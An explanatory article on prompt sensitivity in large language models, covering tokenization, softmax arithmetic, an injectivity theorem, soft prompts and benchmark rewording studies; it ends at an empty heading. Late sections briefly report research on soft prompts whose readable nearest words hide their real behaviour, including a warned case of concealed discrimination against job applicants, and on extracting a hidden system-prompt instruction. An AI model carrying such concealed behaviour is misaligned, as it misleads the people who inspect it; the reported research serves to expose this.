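# Prompt sensitivity in large language models: how small rewordings shift next-token scores

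## How a prompt becomes next-token scores, and what prompt sensitivity is

Prompt sensitivity is how much a large language model's output depends on the wording of a prompt whose meaning stays the same. A large language model is a neural network, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The prompt is the text that a user or a program supplies. A model may answer the same multiple-choice question differently when "Question:" comes before it than when "Please address the following question:" does. Researchers have observed such effects after changes in phrasing, changes in the layout around a question, and small spelling errors.

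A model produces its reply through a series of computations, and rewording the prompt changes the input to the first one.

### From text to a score for every token

Before the network runs, a separate program cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that most English tokens correspond roughly to words, often with a space attached. In their German example, the twelve-word title of a paper by Einstein becomes 27 tokens. Capitalisation can also change the tokens, so an edit that a reader would hardly notice may give the network a different input.

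For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training, and combines it with information about the token's position in the prompt. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, or transformer blocks, usually 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025 draft). Inside a block, an attention step gives each position a weighted sum of information from that position and the ones before it, and a feedforward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. The block adds both results to the vector that came in. The vector at a position after a given layer is called its hidden state.

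In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at the third token, for example, depends only on the first three tokens. Only the hidden state at the last token can draw on the whole prompt, and the model uses it to compute the next-token scores. Rewording an instruction at the top of a prompt doesn't affect the hidden states before the edit, but it can change every hidden state after it, including the last. Adding a word also changes the positions of all later tokens, even though the tokens themselves stay the same.

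What remains is to turn one hidden state into scores. The model multiplies it by a matrix with one row of trained weights for each token in the vocabulary. Each row yields a single number, the logit, which is the raw score of that token as a continuation. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. To get probabilities, the model applies the softmax function: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. With z for the logits,

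p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022), which describes these models in pseudocode, gives the final step as p = softmax(W e), where e is the hidden state and W is the matrix. Every probability is above zero, and they sum to one.

### One question in three wordings

Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a question from MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The question is what "a" + "ab" outputs in Python 3. The options are (A) an error, (B) "aab", (C) "ab" and (D) "a ab", and the correct answer is B. The prompt ends with "Answer:", so a letter is the natural next token.

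Suppose this prompt has three variants. P1 begins with "Question:", P2 with "Please answer the following question:", and P3 with "Please address the following question:". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the vocabulary contains only the four letters, though a real one has many thousands of tokens. The logits in the table are made up.

| Wording | Logits for A, B, C, D | Probabilities for A, B, C, D | Log probability of B | Most probable answer |
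|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1.0, 2.0, 0, 0 | 0.22, 0.61, 0.08, 0.08 | −0.494 | B |
| P2 | 1.8, 1.6, 0, 0 | 0.47, 0.38, 0.08, 0.08 | −0.965 | A |
| P3 | 2.0, 3.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.22, 0.61, 0.08, 0.08 | −0.494 | B |

Under P1, the exponentials of the logits are 2.72, 7.39, 1 and 1, which sum to 12.11, so B's probability is 7.39 / 12.11 = 0.61. Under P2, they are 6.05, 4.95, 1 and 1, which sum to 13.00, so B's probability falls to 0.38 and A becomes the most likely token. Using natural logarithms, the log-probability shift for B from P1 to P2 is −0.965 − (−0.494) = −0.47. Since e to the power 0.47 is 1.6, the rewording divided B's probability by 1.6.

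P3 shows why the comparison uses log probabilities and not the logits themselves. Every logit in P3 is exactly 1.0 higher than in P1. Adding a constant c to all the logits multiplies each exponential by exp(c), above and below the fraction line, and the factor cancels:

exp(z_i + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

P1 and P3 give identical probabilities, even though B's raw logit differs by 1.0 between them. Between P1 and P2 that logit differs by only 0.4, yet the answer changes. Someone who compared only B's raw logit would wrongly conclude that rewording P1 as P3 affects the output more than rewording it as P2.

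Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives a version that makes the relation plainer:

log p(i) = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

A token's log probability is its own logit minus a term that all tokens share. B's log probability falls by 0.47 because its logit falls by 0.40 and the shared term rises by 0.07, mostly due to A's higher logit. A token can therefore lose probability when another token's logit rises, as C does: its logit is zero under both P1 and P2, but its log probability also falls by 0.07.

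Logarithms also simplify the arithmetic for replies of several tokens. The probability of such a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the log probabilities add up. The drawback is that a shift in log probability depends only on the ratio between the old and new probabilities, so it can be large even when both are tiny. A token that goes from 0.0001 to 0.001 shifts by 2.3, five times B's shift in the example, but would still hardly ever appear in a reply.

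### How the model's scores become a reply

The program then picks one token from the distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, which is B under P1 and A under P2. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability, so under P1 it returns B in 61 per cent of draws and A in 22 per cent. With either method, the program appends the chosen token to the prompt and the model computes a new distribution for the next token, repeating until the reply is complete. Each token depends on the ones already chosen, so an early difference can affect later tokens.

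The choice of decoding rule matters when looking for prompt sensitivity in replies. With the same prompt and the same probabilities, greedy decoding in principle returns the same text each time. Under random sampling, two draws from P1 differ about 56 per cent of the time, even though the wording is the same.

Most systems that sample also divide all the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution, and temperatures above 1 flatten it. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which the leading token has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. Unlike adding a constant to the logits, dividing them changes the probabilities, and it also changes the size of a shift. At temperature 0.5, B's probability is 0.85 under P1 and 0.39 under P2, and the shift between the two prompts grows from 0.47 to 0.79, although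 the model and the prompts are the same. Two reported shifts are comparable only if they refer to the same temperature, normally 1.

### Three levels at which the output can change

Researchers interpret "output" in the definition of prompt sensitivity in different ways. The most direct interpretation is the next-token scores, where sensitivity is how far a token's log probability moves between two variants of a prompt. Output can also mean the answer, either the option the model selects or the text it writes. A third interpretation is accuracy on a benchmark, where an evaluator runs all the questions with one template (the fixed text around each question), then with another, and compares the percentages of correct answers.

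The broad usage covers all of these. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, which proposes an index of sensitivity, call two prompts "intent-aligned" if they share the same underlying goal, intent or meaning. Such prompts can differ in wording or template, or contain minor spelling errors. They argue that if a model has no prompt sensitivity, replacing one such prompt with another should barely change the probability of a given response. The response can be anything the model wrote, of any length, right or wrong.

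Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start from the same broad notion, that minor variations in a prompt lead to different results, and then narrow it on purpose. Their quantity is the difference in the log probability of one next token, y, between a prompt p0 and a prompt p1 of similar meaning:

Δ = log p(y | p1) − log p(y | p0)

For multiple-choice questions, they usually take y to be the letter of the correct option, so Δ in the example is −0.47. This narrowing gives them a single smooth quantity to analyse mathematically. In one of their experiments, the average size of Δ was 2.49 for Qwen1.5-4B, a small open model, on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. A shift of that size multiplies or divides a probability by about twelve.

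Liu and Chu acknowledge that the narrow definition follows only one token, ignoring the rest of the distribution and any later tokens in the reply. The definition also depends heavily on what counts as "similar meaning". One of the twelve templates in their main experiments gives the bare question, the options and the word "Answer:". Another opens by telling the model that it is a very helpful AI assistant, and stops after option D. A person would take both as the same request, but only the first ends with a cue that makes a letter the obvious next token. If the letter's probability drops under the second template, it may have spread across other ways of beginning a reply without a different option being favoured.

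### Why a shift at one level need not appear at the next

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, so a rewording changes the answer only if it puts a different token in the lead. In the example, B leads A by 1.0 in logits under P1 and trails by 0.2 under P2, so the answer changes. A fourth wording, with logits 0.2, 0.5, 0 and 0, lowers B's probability to 0.34. This shifts B's log probability by 0.59 from P1, more than P2 did, but the answer remains B because A's probability is only 0.25. On another question, the two leading options might be almost level, with logits of 1.9 for A and 2.0 for B. A rewording that swaps those two values moves B's log probability by only 0.10 but changes the answer. The size of the shift needed to change an answer therefore depends on how close the leading options' logits were before the rewording.

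The scores can thus change considerably while the replies stay identical. Chatterjee and colleagues consider a model sensitive even if it returns the same response to every variant of a prompt, as long as the likelihood of that response varies notably. Someone who only reads the replies of a system that uses greedy decoding could reasonably disagree, since the text they see has not changed.

Accuracy can stay the same even when a model's answers change, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right with one template and 60 with another. The two sets of correct answers may be identical, or they may share as few as 20 questions, in which case the model changed its answer on 80 of the 100 questions with no change in accuracy. Accuracy also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. Chatterjee and colleagues contrast a model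 that gives the same incorrect response to every variant of a question with one that gives a new incorrect response each time. Both score zero on that question under every wording, but the second model's answers are more sensitive to the prompt.

Inferring from accuracy back to scores is safer. If accuracy differs between two templates, some answers must have changed, and if greedy answers changed, so did the scores behind them. (With random sampling, answers can change even when the scores don't, as the 56 per cent of disagreeing draws shows.) But stable accuracy is weak evidence that individual answers are stable, and a large shift in log probability is not enough to establish that any user would receive a different reply.

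### Who is affected

Which level matters depends on how someone uses the model. A program may use the probabilities directly. For example, Jurafsky and Martin describe classifying a sentence's sentiment by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. If such a program accepts a label only when its probability exceeds 0.5, it would accept B under P1 and reject it under the fourth wording, even though B is the most probable answer under both.

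Ordinary users see prompt sensitivity in a model's answers, and they cannot be expected to find the best wording every time. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that there may not even be one wording that works best across different models. They argue that users would generally prefer the less sensitive of two models with similar benchmark results.

A benchmark result obtained with a single template depends on both the model and the template. Switching templates can change two models' accuracy by different amounts, which can reverse their ranking. When Chatterjee and colleagues surveyed the practice in 2024, most existing benchmarks, including MMLU, still reported performance for a single template, and the documents released with new models often contained no analysis of prompt sensitivity.

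## Discrete words and continuous vectors

People tend to call a rewording small when it changes little of the text. But the model computes with vectors, and such a rewording can change those vectors a little or a lot.

### Edits and tokens

Text is discrete, meaning that it changes in whole steps, with nothing halfway between "answer" and "address". Closeness between texts is therefore usually measured by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Changing "answer" to "address" takes five letter edits but only one word edit. Neither count tracks meaning. Those five letter edits leave the request in "Please answer the following question" unchanged, while a single letter edit turns "now" into "not", which means something different.

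Counting in tokens gives yet another result, because a tokenizer does not split text the way a reader does. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 numbered tokens. In the short text below, changing a capital or adding a space in front replaces the first token:

| Text | GPT-2 token numbers |
|---|---|
| "Hello world" | 15496, 995 |
| "hello world" | 31373, 995 |
| " Hello world" (with a space in front) | 18435, 995 |

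A misspelling usually changes the number of tokens as well. The vocabulary has no token for "wrold", so the tokenizer splits it into at least two shorter pieces. Swapping two letters in "world" therefore replaces one token with two or more and moves every later token along by at least one position. A space at the very end of a prompt becomes a separate token, number 220, and occupies the last position, from which the model computes the next-token scores.

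The model uses token IDs only to find rows in its embedding matrix. Tokens 15496 and 18435 both spell "Hello", but the lookup doesn't connect their rows, so any similarity between the two vectors has to come from training.

### Distances between vectors

Suppose that "answer" and "address" are single tokens with the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.) The distance between them is the square root of 0.4² + 0.8², or about 0.89. The halfway point, (0.8, 0.4), is not the embedding of any token, but the model could process it like any other vector. The vector closest in direction may not be the closest in distance. For example, (2, 0) points in the same direction as "answer" but is 1.0 away from it, farther than "address" is.

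A vector can change by any amount, however small, so the model's output has a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the input moves in each direction. Researchers can use gradients to estimate how much a rewording shifts the output. But a typo moves the input from one row of the embedding matrix to another, and the gradient at the starting point may not hold over that whole distance.

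Some jumps have only a small effect inside the model. *TIDE* (2026), which proposes a change to the transformer design, describes tokens so rare in training that their embeddings stay poorly trained and hard to tell apart. When two sentences differed only by one of the paper's example token pairs, their hidden states in a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters stayed close together until the last few layers.

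Liu and Chu found that the distance between the hidden states of same-meaning prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70 through the layers of Llama3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. Some of that growth may occur because the hidden states, which are vectors, get longer. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found that hidden states in models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families grow longer with depth, which increases the distances between them. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average vector length at each layer, they stayed roughly stable from layer to layer. Those distances were between different texts, not rewordings, but the result suggests that a raw figure such as 70 is hard to interpret without knowing the vectors' lengths.

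In the same study, von Strauss related the two kinds of distance by taking pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens and dividing the distance between their last hidden states by the number of positions at which their tokens differ. To see how little the vectors can move per changed token, von Strauss then looked at the lowest one per cent of these ratios among 50,000 sampled pairs. These low ratios tended to fall as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, which von Strauss takes as a sign that longer prompts dampen the effect of an edit.

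That reading is open to doubt. Two texts picked at random differ at nearly every position, so the divisor grows with length almost automatically. Counting positions also makes a small insertion look like a large edit, since one extra token at the front shifts all the others. And the measure describes the pairs that move least, but someone worried about prompt sensitivity needs to know about the edits that move the output most.

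### Why two prompts almost never give the same vector

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the map from prompts to the final hidden state at the last token is injective with probability one, meaning that different prompts always give different states. A model therefore practically never turns different wordings of a prompt into the same hidden state, though this would perhaps be ideal, since the wording would then no longer matter.

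The theorem covers transformers of the kind described earlier, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The initial parameters must be drawn at random from a distribution with a density, such as a normal or uniform distribution. Training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Every component must also be real-analytic, meaning that near each point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials and the softmax function are real-analytic, but ReLU, an activation function that returns zero for every negative input, is not. This requirement excludes few current models. The 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues list, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, all use real-analytic activation functions.

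The proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and considers the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's parameters θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Here r is the final hidden state at the last token. The prompts collide, in the paper's term, wherever h is zero. Since h combines real-analytic functions, it is real-analytic too, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. For example, a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has measure zero because it has no area, so a point picked at random from the sheet lands on it with probability zero.

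One parameter setting that separates the two prompts is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts end in different tokens, one can give those tokens different embeddings and switch off the rest of the network, so that the last hidden state is just the token's embedding plus its position. If the prompts differ only earlier on, one can set an attention head so that the last position draws almost entirely on the first token that differs. Either way h is positive somewhere, so the settings under which these two prompts collide have measure zero. Because there are only finitely many possible prompts, the collision sets for all pairs together still have measure zero. Random starting values therefore avoid every collision with probability one.

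Nikolaou and colleagues show that any finite number of gradient descent steps has zero probability of moving the parameters into a collision. Each step is locally invertible outside a set of measure zero, so it can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but can't flatten it to zero volume. The parameters therefore still have a density after training. This holds for any choice of training batches.

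Someone could build a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. Two texts can also become identical before they reach the network. A tokenizer that ignores capitals turns "Hello" and "hello" into the same tokens, and the theorem doesn't apply because the model receives the same input for both.

### Collision tests and the limits of computer arithmetic

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text, and Python code, and compared the last-token hidden states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions in any model at any layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.129 halfway through. After the last layer, it was 0.620 in one of the paper's tables and 1.274 in another.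 These distances are all far above the paper's collision threshold of 0.000001.

In a second search, the researchers focused on the hardest cases, taking the ten prompts whose hidden states were closest together and appending every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma 3-1B, a small Google model, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again with no collision. Even so, both searches cover a tiny part of all possible prompts.

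The proof assumes real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers store only a limited number of digits, so two vectors that differ in theory may be identical after rounding. Von Strauss points out that the proof does not cover training in finite precision, since the parameters then lie on a finite grid. In practice the limit seems to matter only under coarse rounding. Von Strauss ran LLaMA-3 and Qwen models in a 16-bit format and found no two prompts with identical hidden states, even after rounding those states to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mainly in the deepest layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit weights, but rounding the weights is different because it changes the function that the model computes without forcing nearby hidden states onto the same value.

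Long, repetitive prompts are another possible exception. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the final hidden states of two sequences that differ only by a repeated last token converge as the sequences get longer. At some length the difference becomes too small for the computer to store. This is compatible with the theorem, which requires only that the distance is above zero. The effect is harder to find in ordinary text. When Nikolaou and colleagues varied the length of sampled prompts for GPT-2, the smallest distance rose, then levelled off.

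### Why a shift of exactly zero is the wrong standard

Different hidden states can still produce the same probabilities. In the earlier example, P1 and P3 had different logits but the same probabilities. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the theorem to the next-token distribution.

Hu and colleagues' proof sketch changes only one step. The probabilities are also real-analytic functions of the parameters, so it is again enough to find one setting in which the two prompts give different results. They start from the setting that separates the hidden states, then choose the matrix that produces the logits. Its first two rows are the normalised hidden states for the two prompts, and all other rows are zero. The first token in the vocabulary then has the highest logit under one prompt, and the second token has it under the other.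 The two distributions therefore differ at this setting, so the parameter settings where they coincide have measure zero as well. The extension relies on the same assumptions as the theorem, including the one about unlimited digits.

This construction works for any ordering of the vocabulary, so we can assign the first of those rows to any token of interest, such as the letter of the correct option. That token's probability will then differ between the prompts, which means the log-probability shift of a single answer is also non-zero with probability one.

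A shift of exactly zero is the wrong standard for a model. Every edit that changes the tokens, whether a paraphrase, a typo or an empty line at the end, moves the probabilities, even in a robust model. Liu and Chu explain prompt sensitivity partly by the difficulty of reducing the shift to 0, but a model with negligible sensitivity would not reach 0 either. A measured shift of exactly zero between two different token sequences probably reflects rounding.

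The theorem does not specify how large the shift is. A change of 0.000001 in a log probability would satisfy it, and so would the average change of 2.49 that Liu and Chu measured for Qwen1.5-4B. The theorem also does not imply that any answer changes.

### Why a distance between vectors does not give the size of the shift

The distance between two hidden states need not show how far the scores have moved, as a small example illustrates. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the model computes the logits of two options, A and B, with the rows (1, 0.1) and (0, 0.1). At the hidden state (0, 0), both logits are 0 and each option has a probability of 0.5. Moving to (0, 5), a distance of 5, raises both logits by 0.5 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0), a distance of only 1, raises A's logit to 1 and leaves B's at 0. A's probability rises to 0.73, a log-probability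 shift of 0.38. The shift in the first case is exactly zero because both rows share the value 0.1, the kind of coincidence that the theorem rules out in practice. If the two values were almost equal, the shift would be tiny but not zero.

Experiments by Nikolaou and colleagues support the same conclusion. They wrote prompts with solved examples of translations and additions, and changed only the separator between question and answer, for example from an arrow to a colon. The correct answers stayed the same, but in Llama-3.1-8B the final hidden states at the separators were always at least 4.2 apart for the translations and 8.2 apart for the additions. The researchers also put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before an unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. The model's next word was always "dog", but any two final hidden states were at least 6.2 apart.

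By contrast, one of the closest pairs they found for this model was only 1.27 apart. It consisted of two copies of the same Python code, one with extra line breaks at the end. The copy without them stops in the middle of a setting's name, so the likely next token is the rest of that name. After several line breaks, the next token probably starts something new. This pair may therefore differ more in next-token scores than the pair that was farther apart, although the paper does not report the probabilities.

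### Soft prompts and the words nearest to them

A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that the model receives in place of token embeddings. Training sets their values directly, so they can lie anywhere in the embedding space, while an ordinary prompt can use only the points that belong to tokens. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant introduced this form in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021). Li and Liang's *Prefix-Tuning*, from the same year, is a similar method that adds trained vectors at every layer.

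Training a soft prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The prompt's vectors go in front of the embeddings of each input, the model computes the probability of the correct output, and gradient descent adjusts the vectors to raise that probability. A soft prompt of 14 vectors for GPT-2 Large consists of 17,920 numbers, compared with the model's 774 million parameters.

An obvious way to interpret a prompt made of continuous vectors is to replace each vector with the nearest token and read the result. According to Hu and colleagues, Lester and his co-authors tried this and found that individual tokens were often related to the task, but the string as a whole was largely unreadable.

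Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words can also be perfectly readable and wrong. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, with an extra term in the training objective that pulled the vectors towards a text of their choice:

objective = task loss + 0.01 × (squared distance to the chosen text's embeddings / number of vectors)

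The researchers used 62 such texts, of which 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. They started training from the embeddings of the chosen text. Afterwards they replaced each vector with the token whose embedding had the highest dot product with it, and measured how many words the result shared with the chosen text. For comparison, they trained soft prompts of the same length without the extra term.

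| Task | Accuracy without the pull (%) | Accuracy with the pull (%) | Word overlap with the unrelated text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| Topics of news articles | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question asks for | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

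One soft prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2 per cent accuracy, although its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another soft prompt graded film reviews, and its nearest tokens formed a line of computer code. Pulling the vectors towards a correct description of the task lowered accuracy by about 1.5 per cent on average, about the same as pulling them towards an unrelated description.

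Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that each token is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors in the region around it, and that the network's many layers can treat two of these vectors very differently. In their experiments on film reviews, the largest GPT-2 model lost less accuracy (0.2 per cent) than the smallest (1.2 per cent).

These experiments show that misleading soft prompts exist, but not that they are common, because the researchers trained them to be close to the wrong words. The experiments also covered only classification tasks and one family of models, now old. Even so, they show that a vector doesn't necessarily mean what its nearest token means. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a developer could show customers the harmless text nearest to a soft prompt that discriminates against some job applicants. Closeness between embeddings therefore can't establish that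 two prompts mean the same thing. Results for vectors near a word also don't automatically apply to rewordings, which can only move from one token's embedding to another.

Hu and colleagues instead had the model put a soft prompt into words. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produce sequences of numbers under a hidden instruction to love a certain animal, and trained a soft prompt of 128 vectors on those sequences. They then put the soft prompt in place of the system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the user's message) and asked the model to repeat its system prompt. A search procedure built the reply sentence by sentence, keeping the candidates that best predicted the number sequences. Of 20 texts recovered this way, 18 named the right animal.

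This suggests that a soft prompt can have a meaning expressible in words, even if the nearest tokens do not reveal it. Hu and colleagues did not apply the method to soft prompts trained to sit next to unrelated text, so it does not directly answer Khashabi and colleagues. The method also sometimes fails because the model replies with a generic phrase about being a helpful assistant, and Hu and colleagues caution that the model's descriptions may contain invented details.

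## Writing variants that keep the meaning

Measuring prompt sensitivity requires at least two prompts with the same meaning. Neither edit distance nor embedding similarity can establish this, so someone has to compare the prompts directly. This matters because a model should change its answer when a rewording changes the correct answer.

### Kinds of change

The changes below all start from one made-up prompt: "Question: Which planet in the solar system has the largest mass? A. Earth B. Jupiter C. Mars D. Saturn Answer:".

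| Kind of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | planet | plaent |
| Spacing and punctuation | mass? | mass ? |
| Template | Question: … Answer: | Please answer the following question. … The correct option is |
| Synonyms | largest mass | greatest mass |
| Sentence structure | Which planet in the solar system has the largest mass? | In the solar system, which planet has the largest mass? |
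| Full paraphrase | Which planet in the solar system has the largest mass? | Of all the planets that orbit the Sun, which is the most massive? |
| Order of options | A. Earth B. Jupiter | A. Jupiter B. Earth |
| Order of examples (few-shot prompts only) | A solved question about rivers, then one about mountains | The one about mountains, then the one about rivers |

Researchers classify meaning-preserving variants in different ways. Chatterjee and colleagues generated 60 variants of each prompt from spelling errors, templates and paraphrases, and found that template changes had the largest effect on multiple-choice questions and paraphrases on open-ended ones. Liu and Chu use seven types. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) also tests padding, such as quotation marks or empty lines around the prompt, and augmentation, which adds a persona or an emotional phrase. Augmentation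 adds content, so it arguably isn't a rewording.

Reordering the options moves Jupiter from B to A, so the log-probability shift has to compare the probability of "A" under the new prompt with that of "B" under the original. If the model generally gives one letter a higher probability than another, that difference becomes part of the shift.

### Three standards of sameness

The strictest standard requires variants to have the same truth conditions. Two statements meet it if they are true in exactly the same possible situations, and two questions meet it if they have the same correct answer in all of them. "Which planet has the largest mass?" and "Which planet has the largest diameter?" are both answered by Jupiter, but they fail this standard because a small, dense planet could have more mass than a wider one.

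Sameness of intent is a looser standard than sameness of meaning. Chatterjee and colleagues call prompts "intent-aligned" if they share a goal, and every pair in a set of variants must share it. Two prompts from *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters, 2025) show how much such prompts can differ. The first asks for a brief explanation of an MRI result for a junior physician. The second asks the model to walk the user through the scan as if the user were a medical trainee. Someone could send either prompt for the same purpose, but only the first asks for brevity, and a trainee may know less than a junior physician. A longer, more cautious reply to the second prompt could therefore be a good answer to what it asks.

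The third standard is sameness of task. Romanou and colleagues accept a variant if it leaves the expected correct answer unchanged and removes no information needed to find it. A tester with an answer key can apply this standard easily, and it works well for typos, which are hard to judge by truth conditions. But taken literally, it would also allow the question about diameter, and even "Which planet is fifth from the Sun?", since the answer to both is still Jupiter. The standard suits small edits that leave most of the question in place, but it is too weak on its own for free paraphrases.

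| Kind of change | Same truth conditions | Same intent | Same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Yes, if a reader can recover the word | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Spacing and punctuation | Usually, but not inside code or quotations | Usually | Usually |
| Template | Yes for the question; an instruction has no truth conditions | Yes | Yes, if the expected form of answer stays the same |
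| Synonyms | Only if the words are interchangeable in that sentence | Usually | Often |
| Sentence structure | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Full paraphrase | Needs checking each time | Usually | Needs checking each time |
| Order of options or examples | Yes, unless one option refers to others, as "both A and B" does | Yes | Yes, if the answer key moves with the options |

Some small edits do change the meaning. In the earlier question about what "a" + "ab" outputs in Python, adding a space after the first "a", inside the quotation marks, changes the correct answer from option B to option D. Rearranging a sentence can also change its meaning. "The largest mass in the solar system belongs to which planet?" has nearly the same words as the original question, but it has no correct answer because the largest mass in the solar system is the Sun.

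### Synonyms and sentence structure in 23 models

In 2026, researchers compared how word changes and grammar changes affect 23 models, aiming to keep truth conditions intact in both cases. They used three benchmarks: MMLU; SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are passages from a given text; and AMEGA, which scores how well a model's answers follow medical guidelines.

One pipeline replaced words with synonyms. The other used a parser, a program that labels the grammatical role of each word, and transformed a sentence only where the grammar allowed it. For example, it made an active sentence passive only if the sentence had a subject and a direct object, the subject was not "it", and the main verb was not "have". Other rules moved question words or turned "gave him the book" into "gave the book to him".

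Substituting synonyms lowered average accuracy on MMLU by 7.72 points, while changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.64 points. The drop from synonyms was highly significant for 22 of the 23 models. Synonyms also lowered scores more on the other two benchmarks. Changing sentence structure lowered the SQuAD score, which measures overlap with the correct passage, by 2.72 points. On AMEGA it lowered the score by 0.54 points, compared with 1.25 for synonyms. Some models improved after a change of structure.

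The researchers compared the models' rankings before and after each change with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order. On MMLU it was 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for structure. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so 0.98 means that only two or three pairs swapped places. Rankings moved more on SQuAD (0.93 for synonyms and 0.87 for structure) and AMEGA (0.89 and 0.87), and 0.87 corresponds to about 16 swapped pairs. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th place with synonyms, and GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th with changed structure. Changes of structure disturbed the SQuAD and AMEGA rankings at least as much as synonyms did, although they lowered scores less on average.

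Whether larger models were steadier depended on the benchmark. On MMLU, larger models tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation between size and loss of 0.84 for synonyms and 0.72 for structure. The correlation was negative on SQuAD (−0.47 and −0.79) and, for synonyms, on AMEGA (−0.67). Part of the MMLU pattern may come from the scoring scale, because random guessing scores 25 per cent on questions with four options, and a small model that starts near that level has little accuracy to lose.

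From the gap between 7.72 and 1.64 points, the researchers infer that language models depend more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of grammar. That inference requires the synonyms to have kept the meaning, and one of the researchers' own examples casts doubt on this. The answer option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities". The original phrase names Abraham Maslow's theory in psychology. The new phrase uses plausible synonyms for each word but doesn't name any theory. A student who knows Maslow's theory might guess what the new option refers to, or might reasonably reject it.

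Part of the 7.72 points may therefore reflect changed meaning. The syntax pipeline kept nearly all the words, so it was much less likely to destroy a technical term, and this alone would make synonyms look more harmful. The other MMLU results also fit this explanation. Removing the proper name from an option would hurt every model that knew the name, which would lower all the scores and leave the ranking almost unchanged. Larger models probably know more such names, so their scores could drop further. But real sensitivity to words could produce the same pattern, and a single example can't show how many of the questions were spoiled. Rerunning the test with technical terms left unchanged would show how much of the drop remains.

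Other experiments do not reproduce the gap. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o write word-level, grammatical and free paraphrases for six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. Even the most harmful of the three kinds lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.38 points on average, and none of the six open models lost more than 1.18. The exception was GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, which lost 5.66. GPT-4o is less likely than word-by-word substitution to rename Maslow's theory, which may explain some of the difference. But Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's paraphrase may also standardise the language and make the question easier. In the same experiments, typos and similar word-level damage lowered every model's score by between 6 and 10 points, so a large drop does not by itself show that the meaning changed.

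Changes to sentence structure can also shift results more than synonyms do. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded a prompt that had a model annotate texts from an investor's point of view. Restructuring the clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other wordings, and turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points from the original. Synonyms moved them by only 3.2 points, which was not statistically significant. A single prompt is weaker evidence than a test on three benchmarks, but the result suggests that whether synonyms or sentence structure matters more depends on the text and on how the variants were made.

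### Whether people react to the same changes

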